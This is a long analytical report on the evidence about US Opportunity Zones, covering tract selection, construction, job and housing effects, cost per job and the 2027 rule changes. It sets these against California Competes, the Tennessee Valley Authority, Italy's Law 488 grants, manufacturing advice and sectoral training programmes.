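Empowerment Zone credits paid employers for hiring residents. Opportunity Zones, which Congress created in December 2017, instead reward investors for putting money into poor neighbourhoods, without requiring them to hire residents. This makes them a useful precedent for any policy that subsidises buildings and equipment in the hope that jobs will follow. They are also far larger than earlier federal zones. They cost the US Treasury an estimated $8.2 billion in tax revenue from 2020 to 2024, according to *Employment Outcomes in Opportunity Zones* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Spending on Empowerment Zones and the related Enterprise Communities came to about $1 billion between 1994 and 2004.

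### How the tax relief works

People and companies owe capital gains tax when they sell an asset, such as shares, for more than they paid. The programme offers relief to anyone who puts the gain into a Qualified Opportunity Fund within 180 days. These funds must hold at least 90% of their assets in zone property or in businesses that operate in zones. GAO's *Opportunity Zones* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, sets out the original terms. Investors could delay tax on the old gain until the end of 2026. They would also owe no tax on 10% of that gain if they had held the investment for five years by then, or on 15% if they had held it for seven. If they held the investment for at least ten years, they would owe no tax on its growth.

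Suppose an investor made $1 million by selling shares in 2019 and faced a 20% tax rate. Without the programme, she would have owed $200,000 straight away. By putting the gain into a fund that year, she delayed the bill until 2026 and cut it to $170,000. If the fund's building then doubled in value over ten years, her second $1 million gain would be tax-free, saving her another $200,000. If the building gained nothing, she would not get that second saving. Like other by-right incentives, the relief is therefore largest for the most profitable projects, which need it least.

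A fund must either build something new or, within 30 months, spend more on improving an existing building than the building was worth, not counting the land. If it paid $300,000 for a property and the land accounted for $50,000, it would have to spend more than $250,000 on improvements. This rule excludes buying a building and just waiting for its price to rise, but it doesn't exclude construction that a developer had already planned.

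### How governors chose the tracts

Governors chose 8,764 census tracts, home to about a tenth of Americans, from roughly 42,000 eligible ones. They had 90 days, and the federal government published the list of eligible tracts only partway through. Still, the tracts they chose were poor, with an average poverty rate of 31%, compared with 26% in the eligible tracts they passed over.

But many of the chosen tracts were already improving. *CRE Development Potential and the Selection of Opportunity Zones* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2026) uses a database that records commercial and apartment projects from the time an owner hires an architect, before anyone applies for a permit. Between 2004 and 2017, developers started planning an average of about four projects in each tract that became a zone, compared with 2.6 in other eligible tracts. Glancy and colleagues also cite research by Mary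 Margaret Frank and two co-authors, who found that governors favoured tracts whose representative belonged to their own party. The bias was smaller in states that shared zones out proportionally or relied on local nominations.

From 2018 to 2023, developers started 0.47 more projects per tract in the zones than in other eligible tracts in the same state, a difference of about 75%. The difference shrank to 0.17 when Glancy and colleagues compared tracts with similar numbers of earlier plans, so the governors' choice of tracts explains about two-thirds of the extra construction. Governors may also know things that aren't in planning records, such as which landowners are ready to sell. Glancy and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for such knowledge and estimated that the programme itself raised construction by about 13%, with a range of uncertainty from almost zero to about 26%.

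States also used different criteria to choose zones. Texas said it considered chronic unemployment, low population density and recent disasters, while Indiana wanted places likely to attract investment. Glancy and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, score each state's published criteria on a five-point scale from need to investment potential. In states at the need end, zones had 0.06 more construction projects than similar tracts, compared with 0.22 more in states at the investment potential end.

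Most of that difference comes from the choice of places. In the model, the zones' lead over other eligible tracts would be 0.58 projects larger under a governor who cared only about development than under one who cared only about poverty. The programme would have caused only 0.06 of those projects. A governor who picks growing neighbourhoods will therefore seem to have run a successful programme even if it changes very little.

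### Jobs in the zones and next door

The most thorough study of the zones' effects on jobs is *Understanding the Employment Effects of Opportunity Zones*, by Freedman, Kouchekinia and Neumark (2025). They compared 6,781 designated tracts with 20,296 low-income tracts that were eligible but not chosen. They counted jobs using state unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly every American worker and show where people live as well as where they work. The records run from 2013 to 2022, while most earlier studies stopped within two or three years of the programme's start.

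They first made a simple comparison of changes before and after designation. They then gave more weight to the eligible tracts that had most resembled the zones in the years before 2018. The two comparisons gave very different results:

| Outcome in the zones | Simple comparison | Weighted comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs located in the tract | −0.3% | +1.3% |
| Jobs held by residents | +1.2% | +0.8% |
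| Residents' employment rate | +0.8 points | +0.2 points |
| Residents' poverty rate | −1.2 points | +0.5 points |

The simple comparison suggests that the programme cut poverty but brought no jobs into the zones, while the weighted one suggests nearly the reverse. Before 2018, residents of the future zones had been gaining jobs faster than residents of other eligible tracts, so part of their later improvement continued an existing trend. Workplaces in the future zones had been losing jobs relative to those in other eligible tracts, which hid a small gain after designation. The job figures are more reliable than those for employment rates and poverty, which come from five-year survey averages. With only one such average from before the programme, the weighting could match tracts on their level of poverty but not on whether it was rising or falling.

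Many of the new workplace jobs seem to have come from nearby. When Freedman and colleagues removed tracts bordering a zone from the comparison group, to avoid counting moved jobs twice, the estimated gain fell from 1.3% to 0.9%. They then estimated the change in the bordering low-income tracts themselves, where jobs fell by 0.8%:

gain in the zones: 0.9% × 21.0 million jobs ≈ 189,000

loss in bordering low-income tracts: 0.8% × 19.5 million jobs ≈ 156,000

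share of the gain offset: 156,000 ÷ 189,000 ≈ 83%

The 83% is imprecise. Unrounded percentages give 87%, and the 95% interval for the 0.9% gain runs from about zero to 1.7%. With a second version of the weighting, neither the gain nor the loss is statistically significant at the 5% level. When Freedman and colleagues included better-off neighbouring tracts, jobs in this wider group of neighbours fell by 1.3%, or about 520,000 jobs, nearly three times the gain in the zones. A net loss could occur if the tax break drew investment to places where it was less productive. But a net loss of more than 300,000 jobs is hard to believe, and this comparison covers a much more varied set of tracts. There is good evidence that jobs moved, but the number is uncertain.

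### Who took the new jobs

The average tract in the sample had about 2,000 jobs, so a 1.3% gain is about 26. About 20 of those jobs went to people from tracts that were not low-income, and three to people from low-income tracts outside the programme. Only about three, or fewer than one in eight, went to people who lived in any Opportunity Zone, and residents of the same tract gained none.

Residents held 0.8% more jobs after designation, but the extra jobs were outside the zones. One explanation is that people who already had jobs elsewhere moved in. The share of residents with a degree rose by 0.3 percentage points, the White share rose by 0.7 points and the Hispanic share fell by 0.3 points. More residents had moved in within the past year than before designation, including from other metropolitan areas. Freedman and colleagues conclude that newcomers, not existing residents, probably hold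 most of the extra jobs.

This evidence is indirect because it does not follow individuals. The changes are also small and come from the same five-year survey averages as the poverty figures. The estimated rise in poverty fits poorly with an inflow of better-off people. But the commuting records are more precise, and they show that the residents' gain did not come from workplaces inside the zones.

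The programme worked better in cities. In towns and cities of more than 50,000 people and the built-up areas around them, workplace jobs rose by about 3% and residents' jobs by about 2%. In rural zones both changes were slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Urban zones tend to be poorer and closer to other zones, but neither difference explained the gap in jobs. Freedman and colleagues could not tell whether rural zones had attracted less money or gained less from each dollar.

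The paper's 2026 revision, *Understanding the Labor Market Impacts of Place-Based Policies*, keeps these conclusions and adds a model that can explain them. The model assumes that buildings and equipment raise the productivity of skilled workers more than that of unskilled workers. Cheaper capital then leads firms to hire more skilled people, many of whom live elsewhere, and some of them move in if the neighbourhood becomes more pleasant. In this model, a capital subsidy would do little for poorer residents even if it caused a lot of investment. By the same reasoning, a subsidy for AI equipment could also favour skilled workers.

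### More building and faster growth in cities

Other researchers have found larger benefits. Arefeva, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Capital Gains Taxes on Business Creation and Employment*, estimated that designation raised employment growth in metropolitan areas by 3.0 to 4.5 percentage points in its first two years. The growth covered several industries and lasted into 2021. Freedman and colleagues' estimate of 3% for urban zones is at the bottom of that range, so the two teams' results for cities are closer than their headline figures. Arefeva's team also found that people from other tracts probably took most of the new jobs.

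The two teams disagree about neighbouring tracts. Arefeva's team found that jobs increased in tracts bordering a zone, an effect that faded quickly with distance, while Freedman's team found losses there. Arefeva's main results come from a commercial database of businesses up to 2021, and the estimated job gains were smaller when the team used official employment records. Freedman's team had an extra year of the official records, which are the better source for counting jobs, but its estimates for neighbouring tracts are imprecise.

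The evidence on construction is more consistent. *Locally Optimal Place-Based Policies* (Wheeler 2022) examines new building in nearly 12,000 tracts of 47 large cities. Zone designation raised a tract's chance of having a new building project in a given month by 2.9 percentage points, or about a fifth. Designation also raised the chance by one point within two kilometres of a zone, perhaps because new homes bring customers to new shops and new shops attract residents. Allowing for these spillovers, Wheeler estimated that the programme raised new development across whole cities by 2.7%. He estimated that a better choice of tracts would have raised it by 4.5%, and the worst possible choice by 0.8%.

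Wheeler saw no sign that zones and similar tracts had been on different paths before 2018. But his records begin when a project is ready to go ahead, while Glancy's begin at the design stage, where the paths had differed widely. Some of the building that began soon after designation was probably already being designed before it. Glancy and colleagues' 13% is therefore a better estimate of what the programme caused than Wheeler's 20.5%, although the two studies measured different things and Glancy's margin of error includes both figures.

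The largest claims concern housing and come from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), which published the 2015 paper that first proposed the zones and still campaigns for them. EIG's *Opportunity Zones* estimated that the programme had added 313,000 homes by the third quarter of 2024, at about $26,000 each in lost tax. The group counted homes using postal service records of occupied and vacant addresses. *The Impact of Opportunity Zones on Housing Supply*, EIG's updated paper by Glasner, Ozimek and Lettieri, puts the total at about 416,000 by early 2025, or 47.5 homes per tract. Six more months of building is unlikely to explain an increase of a third, so the estimate probably also depends on the choice of data or method.

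EIG's *OZs Caused a Surge in Housing Supply* (2026) also finds that developers would not otherwise have built 97 of every 100 extra homes in the zones or within five kilometres of them. EIG has an interest in the programme, which is a reason to check its figures, but it discloses its role, publishes its methods and uses official data. Freedman and colleagues also found more residential addresses in the zones.

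The weak point is the but-for share, the proportion of new homes that the programme caused. The updated EIG paper puts it at 41%, while the 13% increase in construction in Glancy's model implies about 11%. EIG matched tracts on their past growth in addresses, but an apartment block gets addresses only when it is finished, years after planning begins. Two tracts with the same growth before 2018 could therefore have had very different numbers of projects on the way. In the five years to 2024, the zones gained about 650,000 new addresses. If the programme caused 11% of them, it added about 72,000 homes, and each cost about $115,000 in lost tax instead of $26,000. Glancy's figure leaves out single-family houses and includes commercial buildings, so this calculation shows only how much the cost per home depends on the but-for share.

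The cost is uncertain too. The $8.2 billion covers 2020 to 2024, before any investor could have reached the ten years needed for tax-free growth, so it leaves out what may become the most expensive part of the relief. But the Treasury will collect much of the tax that investors delayed. EIG cites an official forecast that the programme will raise more than $16 billion between 2024 and 2028 as that tax falls due.

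### House prices and lending

Several studies found little or no effect. Chen, Glaeser and Wessel found a negligible change in house prices across the country between 2018 and 2020, and a study of Florida found little or no change in the prices of homes or commercial property. Snidal and Li found no increase in lending to home buyers or businesses by 2019, and another study found no increase in small-business lending in Chicago. Seven years into the programme, Mitre-Becerril (2025) found signs of more equity investment and construction in 31 large cities, but little change in small-business loans, property prices, poverty, employment or incomes.

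Glasner and colleagues object that studies ending in 2019 measured effects too early, because the government finished writing the investment rules only in December of that year. The objection is fair for the lending studies and for the first study of residents, by Freedman, Neumark and Shantanu Khanna (2023), which found no gain in employment rates. It does not apply to Mitre-Becerril's results or to Freedman's later ones.

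House prices are harder to interpret. New homes add to supply, which lowers prices, while new shops and better streets raise demand, which pushes prices up. Flat prices could mean that neither happened or that the two effects cancelled out. Wheeler found that home values in the cities he studied rose by 3.4% by 2020 but rents did not rise. If that is right, existing homeowners gained without tenants paying more, at least in the first few years.

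Some evidence also suggests that landowners captured part of the tax relief. Wheeler cites a study of commercial property that found no general rise in prices in the zones, but a 10% to 20% rise for vacant plots and redevelopment sites. Only new or heavily improved buildings qualify for the tax benefit, so a buyer would pay extra for land to build on but not for a finished office. An average over all properties could easily miss this capitalization of the tax benefit into land prices.

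### Why the results differ

Most of these findings are compatible. The programme subsidises construction, so its effects appear first in construction. A new apartment building adds homes and some temporary building work, but only a few permanent jobs, such as managing the property. A hotel or warehouse adds more permanent jobs, but they are not reserved for zone residents. Studies have therefore found the clearest gains in building projects, smaller gains in jobs located in the zones, and little effect on residents' employment and poverty.

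Location explains some of the remaining differences. Wheeler studied large cities and Arefeva's main result covers metropolitan areas, where building and jobs responded most. National averages include rural zones with no measurable gain and zones that had received no money. Early investment reached only 16% of the zones, and a third still had none by 2022. An average gain of 1.3% could therefore come from a few zones with much larger gains and many with none.

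EIG's figure implies 47 extra homes in an average zone, but Freedman and colleagues found that the adult population rose by only 0.07%, or about three people per tract. Some of the new homes may have been empty, and many opened after the middle of the 2019–2023 survey period. If the homes were occupied and the programme caused all of them, later surveys should show a much larger rise in population.

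### What officials know about the money

Opportunity Zone funds held more than $108 billion in assets at the end of 2024, according to GAO, but there is no public list of what they bought. Officials and specialists told GAO that most of the money had gone into property, especially rental apartments. Existing businesses find the scheme difficult to use. One state told GAO that the ten-year holding period suits buildings but not companies, whose investors may want their money back sooner. Under those rules, a data centre would be easier to invest in than a software firm.

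In 2025 GAO surveyed the states, Washington DC and the US territories, and received 54 replies. Twenty-nine respondents were unsure whether the programme's overall effect had been positive or negative, up from 20 in 2020. The number reporting a positive effect fell from 20 to 11. Only 24 knew of any investment in their area, and 22 of those thought there was probably more they had not heard about. Eight reported more jobs, and 11 reported more housing. These answers are impressions, so they are weak evidence about the programme's effects, but they show that governments had little information for judging a very large subsidy.

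State officials said the money tended to go to urban zones with good infrastructure and development already under way. Officials in one state said the programme had "turbocharged" projects in areas that already had housing and shops. Developers there may have built more, or only built sooner and with a larger profit. Representatives of one fund said so much zone money had gone into their area that they struggled to let apartments there.

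### The second round from January 2027

Congress made the programme permanent in July 2025, in the law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. New zones take effect on 1 January 2027, and governors will choose again every ten years. Governors could start submitting nominations on 1 July 2026, almost a year after the law passed, and the Treasury has until 28 December at the latest to approve them. The main changes are:

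| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Income test | Median family income up to 80% of the area's | Up to 70% |
| Poverty test | Poverty rate of at least 20% | At least 20%, with income no higher than 125% of the area's |
| Better-off neighbouring tracts | A few allowed | Not allowed |
| Tax on the original gain | Due by the end of 2026 | Due five years after investing |
| Share of the original gain left untaxed | 10% after five years, 15% after seven | 10% after five years, or 30% in rural funds |
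| Required spending on an existing building | More than its value | The same, but only half as much in rural zones |

A tract has to pass only one of the first two tests. GAO estimates that about a quarter fewer tracts are eligible than before and that about 31% of existing zones no longer qualify. Glancy and colleagues simulated the new rules, assuming that governors kept their old preferences. In the simulation, the average poverty rate in the zones rose by two or three percentage points, and the programme generated 0.01 or 0.02 fewer construction projects per tract, out of a total effect of only 0.09 to 0.15, depending on governors' preferences. Restricting eligibility also reduced construction more than persuading governors to care more about poverty did, because it ruled out moderately poor tracts where developers wanted to build.

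The new tests may not reduce windfalls. Governors still choose about a quarter of the eligible tracts, and they have had a year to prepare instead of a few months. Officials in six states told GAO that they preferred tracts that would attract investors. If governors succeed in choosing such tracts, simple comparisons will exaggerate the programme's effect even more than in the first round.

The extra help for rural zones addresses a real weakness, but it is modest. An investor who puts in a $1 million gain and pays tax at 20% would save $60,000 of the tax on that gain in a rural fund and $20,000 in any other, a difference of 4% of the investment. Representatives of one fund told GAO that building costs are similar in rural areas but rents are usually lower. The 4% would make up for only a small difference in rent. Six of the 16 funds GAO interviewed were interested in rural projects, while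 four did not expect the change to matter much. The lower spending requirement makes it easier to renovate old buildings, but it also lets investors claim the relief for less construction.

New reporting rules could make the second round easier to evaluate. Each year, funds must now report the value of their assets and investments, any housing involved and their full-time employment. The Treasury must publish yearly totals and, from the sixth year, report on changes such as job creation and poverty. But privacy law generally prevents it from publishing figures that cover fewer than 20 investments, so information on a single zone may be unavailable. The employment figures will not include where workers live, so researchers will still need commuting records.

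## Programmes with better results

Some programmes have better evidence behind them than enterprise zones or Opportunity Zones. One is a Californian tax credit that officials award to selected firms, which can claim it only after hiring. Others pay for something that can outlast the subsidy, such as a power network, better management or workers' skills.

### How California Competes chooses firms

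When California abolished its enterprise zones in 2013, it made the California Competes Tax Credit its main tool for attracting jobs. Firms anywhere in the state can apply, but they have to bid. Each applicant tells the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development how much credit it wants, and how much hiring and investment it would do in return over the next five years. Officials turn the bid into a score:

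score = credit requested ÷ (five years' pay for new staff + investment)

A lower score is better, because the state gives up less tax for each dollar the firm promises to spend. Officials rank the bids from the lowest score upwards and draw a line where the requests add up to twice the money available. In this invented round, they have $4 million to award:

| Applicant | Credit requested | Pay and investment promised | Score | Running total of requests |
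|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery maker | $2 million | $100 million | 0.02 | $2 million |
| Insurer | $3 million | $60 million | 0.05 | $5 million |
| Food processor | $3 million | $30 million | 0.10 | $8 million |
| Film studio | $1 million | $8 million | 0.125 | $9 million |

The film studio misses the cutoff, and the other three compete for the $4 million. A firm can't aim to land just inside the cutoff, because it depends on what the other applicants request.

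A firm skips the ranking and goes straight to the next stage if its chief executive or finance chief certifies that, without the credit, it would take the project to another state, or cut or move jobs. Since 2017, the same has applied to firms that promise to locate at least 75% of their new full-time jobs in areas of high poverty or unemployment.

Officials then study each remaining bid and may question the firm. They look for firms whose decisions the credit is most likely to change, and also consider how important a firm is to innovation in the state. They negotiate yearly targets for staff numbers, pay and investment, and a committee votes on the contracts in public. A firm that misses a year's targets can't claim that year's credit until it catches up. Firms must also keep the jobs for three years after the five-year contract ends.

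The largest award in the programme's early years went to Tesla, which promised to grow from about 6,500 employees to 11,000 and invest $2.4 billion. Most awards were far smaller. The average was about $865,000, and half the winners promised 31 jobs or fewer. In a typical round, 82 of 284 applicants won.

Many firms did not deliver everything they had promised. Hyman, Freedman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Firm Responses to Hiring and Investment Subsidies* that the state recaptured 37% of the credits it had offered, although the most common outcome for an award was no recapture. Some companies voluntarily gave up their credits when they saw they would miss their targets.

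California had learned from Texas, which gave companies cash grants and had to ask for the money back when they fell short. In 2010 a watchdog group reported that two-thirds of the 50 Texan recipients it examined had missed their job targets, and that the state had mostly failed to recover the money. *Combining Rules and Discretion in Economic Development Policy* (Freedman, Neumark and Khanna, 2021) explains that California responded by setting yearly targets and offering a tax credit instead of cash. The drawback is that firms must pay for their own expansion first, which is hardest for new or struggling ones.

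### How many jobs the credit caused

Hyman and colleagues used the cutoff for a regression discontinuity comparison, following about 1,700 applicants with revenues above $2 million through Census Bureau records of their workplaces. Firms just inside and just outside the cutoff had similar employment before they applied. Two to three years afterwards, those just inside employed about 30% more people in California. A method that uses all the applicants and allows for repeat applications gives an estimated gain of about 11%.

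The 30% figure needs care. Neumark, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *A Hiring Incentive that Works*, present it as the gain at firms that received an award. But it is the gain at firms that scored well enough for officials to consider them, and most of those got nothing. Scoring just inside the cutoff raised a firm's chance of an award by 16 percentage points, from about 19% to 35%. If the credit explains the whole difference in growth, then:

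effect of winning = effect of scoring inside the cutoff ÷ rise in the chance of winning

30% ÷ 0.16 ≈ 190%

Winners would have had to nearly triple their workforce within three years. That is hard to believe, because applicants near the cutoff already employed an average of 455 people in California, and winners promised an average of 101 new jobs over five years. The 11% estimate implies a gain of about 70% at winning firms, which is still large.

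The incentive was also small, since scoring inside the cutoff reduced the average applicant's state tax bill by only about 4%. A 30% rise in employment is nearly twice the strongest response to a tax cut of that size that Hyman and colleagues cite from research on payroll taxes, while an 11% rise is within the range of that research. The study is therefore good evidence that the credit raised employment, but much weaker evidence of the size of the increase.

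It also tests whether firms moved jobs from other states. The average applicant had about 14% of its employees outside California. If its Californian workforce grew by 30% and nothing else changed, that share would fall to about 11%. If it had also moved jobs into California, the share would have fallen further. In the least favourable estimate, the share fell by one point, so large transfers within firms are unlikely. An 11% gain in California would produce roughly the same fall on its own, which is another reason to prefer the cautious estimate.

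This test covers only jobs within the same company. Hyman and colleagues did not count jobs at competitors, and their direct estimates of employment in other states are too imprecise to rule out sizeable losses. But revenue per employee held up, so firms don't seem to have chosen worse locations to collect the credit.

### The estimate of $3,315 per job

In the other evaluation, Freedman, Neumark and Khanna studied neighbourhoods instead of firms. They compared census tracts where applicants won with tracts where losing applicants had proposed similar numbers of jobs. They gave more weight to tracts whose applicants had scored close to the cutoff, and used survey records of where people work. In the final version of this research, each subsidised job brought nearly three more people to work in the tract. They could not tell how many of these people worked for the subsidised firm, its suppliers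 or local shops.

Neumark and colleagues use this result to estimate that the programme cost about $3,315 per job. That is very low beside the $9,100 to $75,000 that David Neumark had earlier estimated for hiring credits focused on the unemployed. The figure depends heavily on the number of jobs that came with each subsidised one. The average award was worth about $8,600 for each job the firm promised ($865,000 ÷ 101). Ignoring recaptured credits:

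| Jobs gained for each job promised | Cost per job |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | about $3,300 |
| 2 | about $4,300 |
| 1 | about $8,600 |
| 0.25 | about $34,000 |

A figure near three is high, since Bartik and a co-author consider 1.7 to 2.0 plausible for a whole state, and a single census tract should capture only part of that. In the 2021 version of the research, the estimate fell from 4.0 to 3.0 after allowing for how many jobs firms had proposed in each tract, and to 2.7 after also allowing for the tract's initial employment. Firms tend to propose jobs in places that are already growing, and any such growth that the calculation missed would make the credit look more effective than it was. The estimate also counts jobs that moved in from elsewhere in California, although it leaves out new jobs at suppliers in other tracts.

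Even so, the credit would remain fairly cheap if each promised job brought only one job, unless most of the winners would have hired the same people anyway. The comparison with losing applicants makes that unlikely but can't rule it out.

Neumark and colleagues also estimate benefits of up to $5.66 for every dollar spent, mainly from the pay in the new jobs. A person who leaves another job for a subsidised one gains only the difference in pay, so the benefit depends on how many workers would otherwise have been unemployed.

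### Who gained, and what is still unknown

The jobs went mostly to people who lived in other tracts. Neumark and colleagues found essentially no gain for residents of the tracts where the winning firms were located, which is unsurprising because the programme does not require local hiring. Employment rose by a similar proportion among people in poverty and people above the poverty line, but graduates gained more than people without a degree.

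The programme also helps the poorest places less than a zone is meant to. Its priority areas cover about a third of California's postal codes, so a firm can qualify without locating in the most distressed neighbourhoods. Hyman and colleagues' estimates of growth in the priority areas are imprecise, and they are close to zero under the cautious method. Freedman and Neumark accept this trade-off, arguing that creating many jobs may require giving up tight targeting, and that helping the most distressed areas may require a more involved programme.

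Nobody knows whether the jobs last, because the earliest contracts require firms to keep them for eight years and the records end in 2019, before that period is over. California has a large and unusual economy, and the credit reached only a tiny fraction of its businesses. A bigger programme would have to accept weaker applicants. Neumark and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be an upper limit on what such a programme can achieve.

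The same small team produced both evaluations, and independent researchers have not yet repeated them. But the team is not inclined to find that subsidies work. Neumark's research on California's enterprise zones helped persuade the state to abolish them.

It is also impossible to tell which part of the design produced the gains, because California changed from small zones to the whole state, from automatic credits to chosen firms, and from payments for past hires to payments for future targets all at once. Freedman and Neumark think officials' freedom to choose was important, but they say this is partly an impression from watching the staff at work.

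### Power, roads and universities

While California Competes changes what a particular firm does, public investment can change what any firm in an area is able to do. The longest-running evidence on this comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to modernise one of the poorest regions in the United States. It built hydroelectric dams, a 650-mile navigation canal and a large road network, and sold electricity to towns and cooperatives in the region at reduced rates. At its peak in the early 1950s, the federal subsidy was worth about 10% of the average household's income. From 1959, Congress required the power system to pay for itself, and the subsidy almost disappeared.

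Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, studied which gains lasted once the Tennessee Valley lost its subsidy. They compared the Valley with similar counties in regions where Congress had considered creating similar authorities but political infighting prevented it. Between 1930 and 1960, the Valley gained jobs in both farming and manufacturing. Between 1960 and 2000, it lost all the extra farm jobs, but manufacturing employment kept growing faster there than in the comparison counties. Factories paid better than farms, so the region's income stayed higher for decades after the subsidy ended.

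The national result is less encouraging about clusters. Kline and Moretti estimate that the programme's long-run benefits were worth $23.8 billion and its costs $17.3 billion. All of the net benefit came from the infrastructure, which made workers more productive. The Valley also gained because manufacturers became more productive as they clustered there, but other regions lost an equal amount as they became less dense. These national estimates are less certain than the comparison between counties because they rely on a model of the whole economy.

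The Tennessee Valley is also an extreme case. Many residents had no electricity, and new power lines could bring in industries that had been impossible there. A modern town already has power, so the same spending would change less. But it may still matter who receives the electricity. The Authority supplied homes and businesses across a whole region, while a grid connection built for one data centre supplies one customer.

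Universities have some of the same lasting effects, but governments rarely stop funding them, so there is little evidence on what would last without the money. In a 2023 study, Michael Andrews compared American counties that won a new college with counties that narrowly lost one. The winners then produced about 62% more patents a year. Much of the gain seems to have come from people the college drew to the county, not from its own staff and graduates.

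The local advantage from research can also fade. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied agricultural research stations that American colleges opened in the late 19th century. Farms close to a station became more productive than distant ones for about 20 years, but the gap then mostly closed as cars, telephones and travelling advisers carried the discoveries further away. This was good for farming as a whole, but a town that hopes for a permanent lead from a research centre should expect it to fade. AI methods should spread much faster because researchers publish them online.

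### Grants for investment

Italy ran a far larger test of conditional support. Under Law 488, the government gave firms nearly €26 billion between 1996 and 2007 to build, expand or modernise their premises, mostly in the poorer south. It scored each project on the firm's own investment relative to the grant requested, the jobs promised, and how the request compared with a European benchmark. Within each region, it funded projects in order of score until the money ran out.

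Firms received the grant in three equal parts. The first came soon after the award, the second once they had completed two-thirds of the project, and the last when they finished. A firm that missed a stage lost the remaining payments and might have to repay the earlier ones. The first payment gave firms some cash at the start, which California's credit does not, but exposed the government to more risk.

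*Making Subsidies Work* (Cingano, Palomba and colleagues, 2025) compared firms just above the funding cutoff with firms just below it. Firms above the cutoff invested 43% more over the three years of the subsidy and employed 11% more people at the end of it. The employment gap kept growing after the payments stopped, reaching 17% six years after the award. An earlier evaluation of the same subsidy law had concluded that firms merely brought forward investments they were already planning. If the subsidy had done only that, the gap should have shrunk as the other firms caught up.

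Cingano and colleagues found no sign that similar firms nearby had lost jobs as a result. But the new jobs were expensive, at about €178,000 each. A job cost €68,000 in the north and centre of the country and €241,000 in the south. These figures are not directly comparable with California's, because they count only jobs at the firms that received grants, not those at suppliers and shops.

British evidence on discretionary grants is similar. Under Regional Selective Assistance, firms in eligible areas could apply for help with investment, and officials decided whether they needed it. In a 2019 study, Chiara Criscuolo and three colleagues used changes in the European rules on which areas were eligible to estimate the scheme's effects. Raising the maximum grant by ten percentage points of a project's cost increased manufacturing employment in an area by about 10%. The gains came only from small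 firms, as large firms took the money without expanding, even though officials had approved their applications. The study measures what happened when areas gained or lost eligibility, so it gives little guidance on how long jobs last without support.

### Advice for small manufacturers

Advice is cheaper than investment grants, and some of its effects have lasted longer. In the United States, a network of publicly funded centres helps small manufacturers improve production. In 1999, Ron Jarmin found that value added per worker grew by 3.4% to 16% more over five years at plants that used the centres than at other plants. But owners who ask for advice may already be better managers, so part of that gain could have happened without the centres.

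A post-war programme in Italy provides a stronger test. In the 1950s, the American government paid for managers from some Italian firms to study factories in the United States, and helped other firms buy advanced machines. It then cut the budget unexpectedly, leaving some eligible firms without either. In another 2019 study, Michela Giorcelli followed the firms for two decades. Those that had sent managers had higher sales, employment and productivity than the excluded firms for at least 15 years. Those that received machines also improved, but only briefly.

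This is a warning for AI adoption funds, because a subsidised software licence is more like a machine than a study trip, and it will be out of date sooner than a lathe. The benefits of help with reorganising work around AI might last longer, though nobody has yet tested this over a comparable period. The Italian result comes from a poor country that was catching up with the world's most productive factories, and a British accountancy firm in 2026 probably has less to copy.

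### Training for jobs that employers are filling

Some training programmes choose an occupation with vacancies nearby, such as nursing or computer support, and design the course around what employers in that occupation want. They usually interview applicants, then teach those they select technical and workplace skills and help them find a job. Because there are often more suitable applicants than places, researchers have been able to allocate places by lottery, which is the most reliable way to measure a programme's effects.

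Lawrence Katz and three colleagues reviewed these trials in 2022. After training, people who had won a place by lottery earned between 12% and 34% more than those who had lost. The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs, not just from more people being in work. In San Antonio, Texas, Project QUEST trained people for health care jobs, and nine years after enrolling they still earned about $5,000 a year more than the comparison group. A certificate that many employers recognise remains useful if one of them closes or the worker moves away.

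No zone tax credit has comparable evidence of lasting gains for individuals, but the trials have limits. Interviews exclude many applicants, sometimes most, so the results apply to people who are ready for a demanding course. Results also differed widely between providers that followed the same model. And the lotteries don't measure effects on people outside the trial. If a hospital has 50 vacancies and fills them with trainees instead of other applicants, the trainees gain and local employment stays the same. Training is most likely to raise total employment where employers can't otherwise find the staff.

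### Do officials choose better than rules?

These programmes differ in what they buy, but none of them pays every firm in an area automatically:

| Programme | Who chooses | When the money is paid | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Competes | A formula, then officials | After the firm meets each year's targets | 2–3 years after applying |
| Law 488 grants | A formula that later included politicians' points | In three parts as the project advances | 6 years after the award |
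| Tennessee Valley Authority | The Authority's board, which chose the counties | As public works are built | About 40 years after most subsidy ended |
| Employer-linked training | Providers, who interview applicants | To the provider, for the course | 9 years or more after enrolment |

Letting officials choose among firms could improve results because they can refuse money to firms that don't need it. In the first round of Empowerment Zones, which had better results than most state zones, officials also chose the places and local projects, and the zones received large block grants. But official choice doesn't guarantee good results. Officials also selected the firms for the Michigan credit, which was decisive in only about 8% of cases.

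California's results don't show whether officials chose better firms than a formula would have either, because the cutoff comparison measures the effect of being considered by officials. Hyman and colleagues found that winners had been growing faster than losers before they applied. Officials may have recognised firms that were ready to expand and needed only a little help, or they may equally have picked firms that would have expanded without it.

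California's scoring formula has its own weakness, because it gives higher scores to firms that ask for less. A company that has already decided to build a $100 million factory can request $2 million, or 2% of the cost, and beat a company that needs 10% to go ahead. The score doesn't show whether a factory would be built anyway, so someone has to judge that separately.

Italy's programme allows a direct comparison, because politicians began to influence it partway through. From 1998, regional governments could add points for the municipalities, industries and types of investment they preferred. Cingano and colleagues estimated what each job would have cost if the government had ranked the same applicants in other ways:

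| How the government ranks projects | Estimated cost per new job |
|---|---|
| Objective rules and politicians' points (the real system) | €178,000 |
| Objective rules alone | about €158,000 |
| Politicians' points alone | about €253,000 |

Firms that the politicians ranked highly grew more in percentage terms after receiving a grant. But those firms were smaller and asked for more money, so each euro created fewer jobs. They were also more often in places where many young people were neither working nor studying. The extra cost could come from helping poorer areas, which was one of the programme's aims, or from favours to supporters. The estimates cannot separate the two.

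The Italian result is therefore a reason to be wary of political preferences, but only weak evidence against the kind of judgement that California's officials exercise. Italian politicians set their points before they knew who would apply, so they could not have used information about individual firms. Officials who meet each firm know more, but they also have more opportunity to favour friends. Governors favoured tracts that their own party represented when they chose Opportunity Zones, and New York officials redrew zone boundaries around particular buildings.

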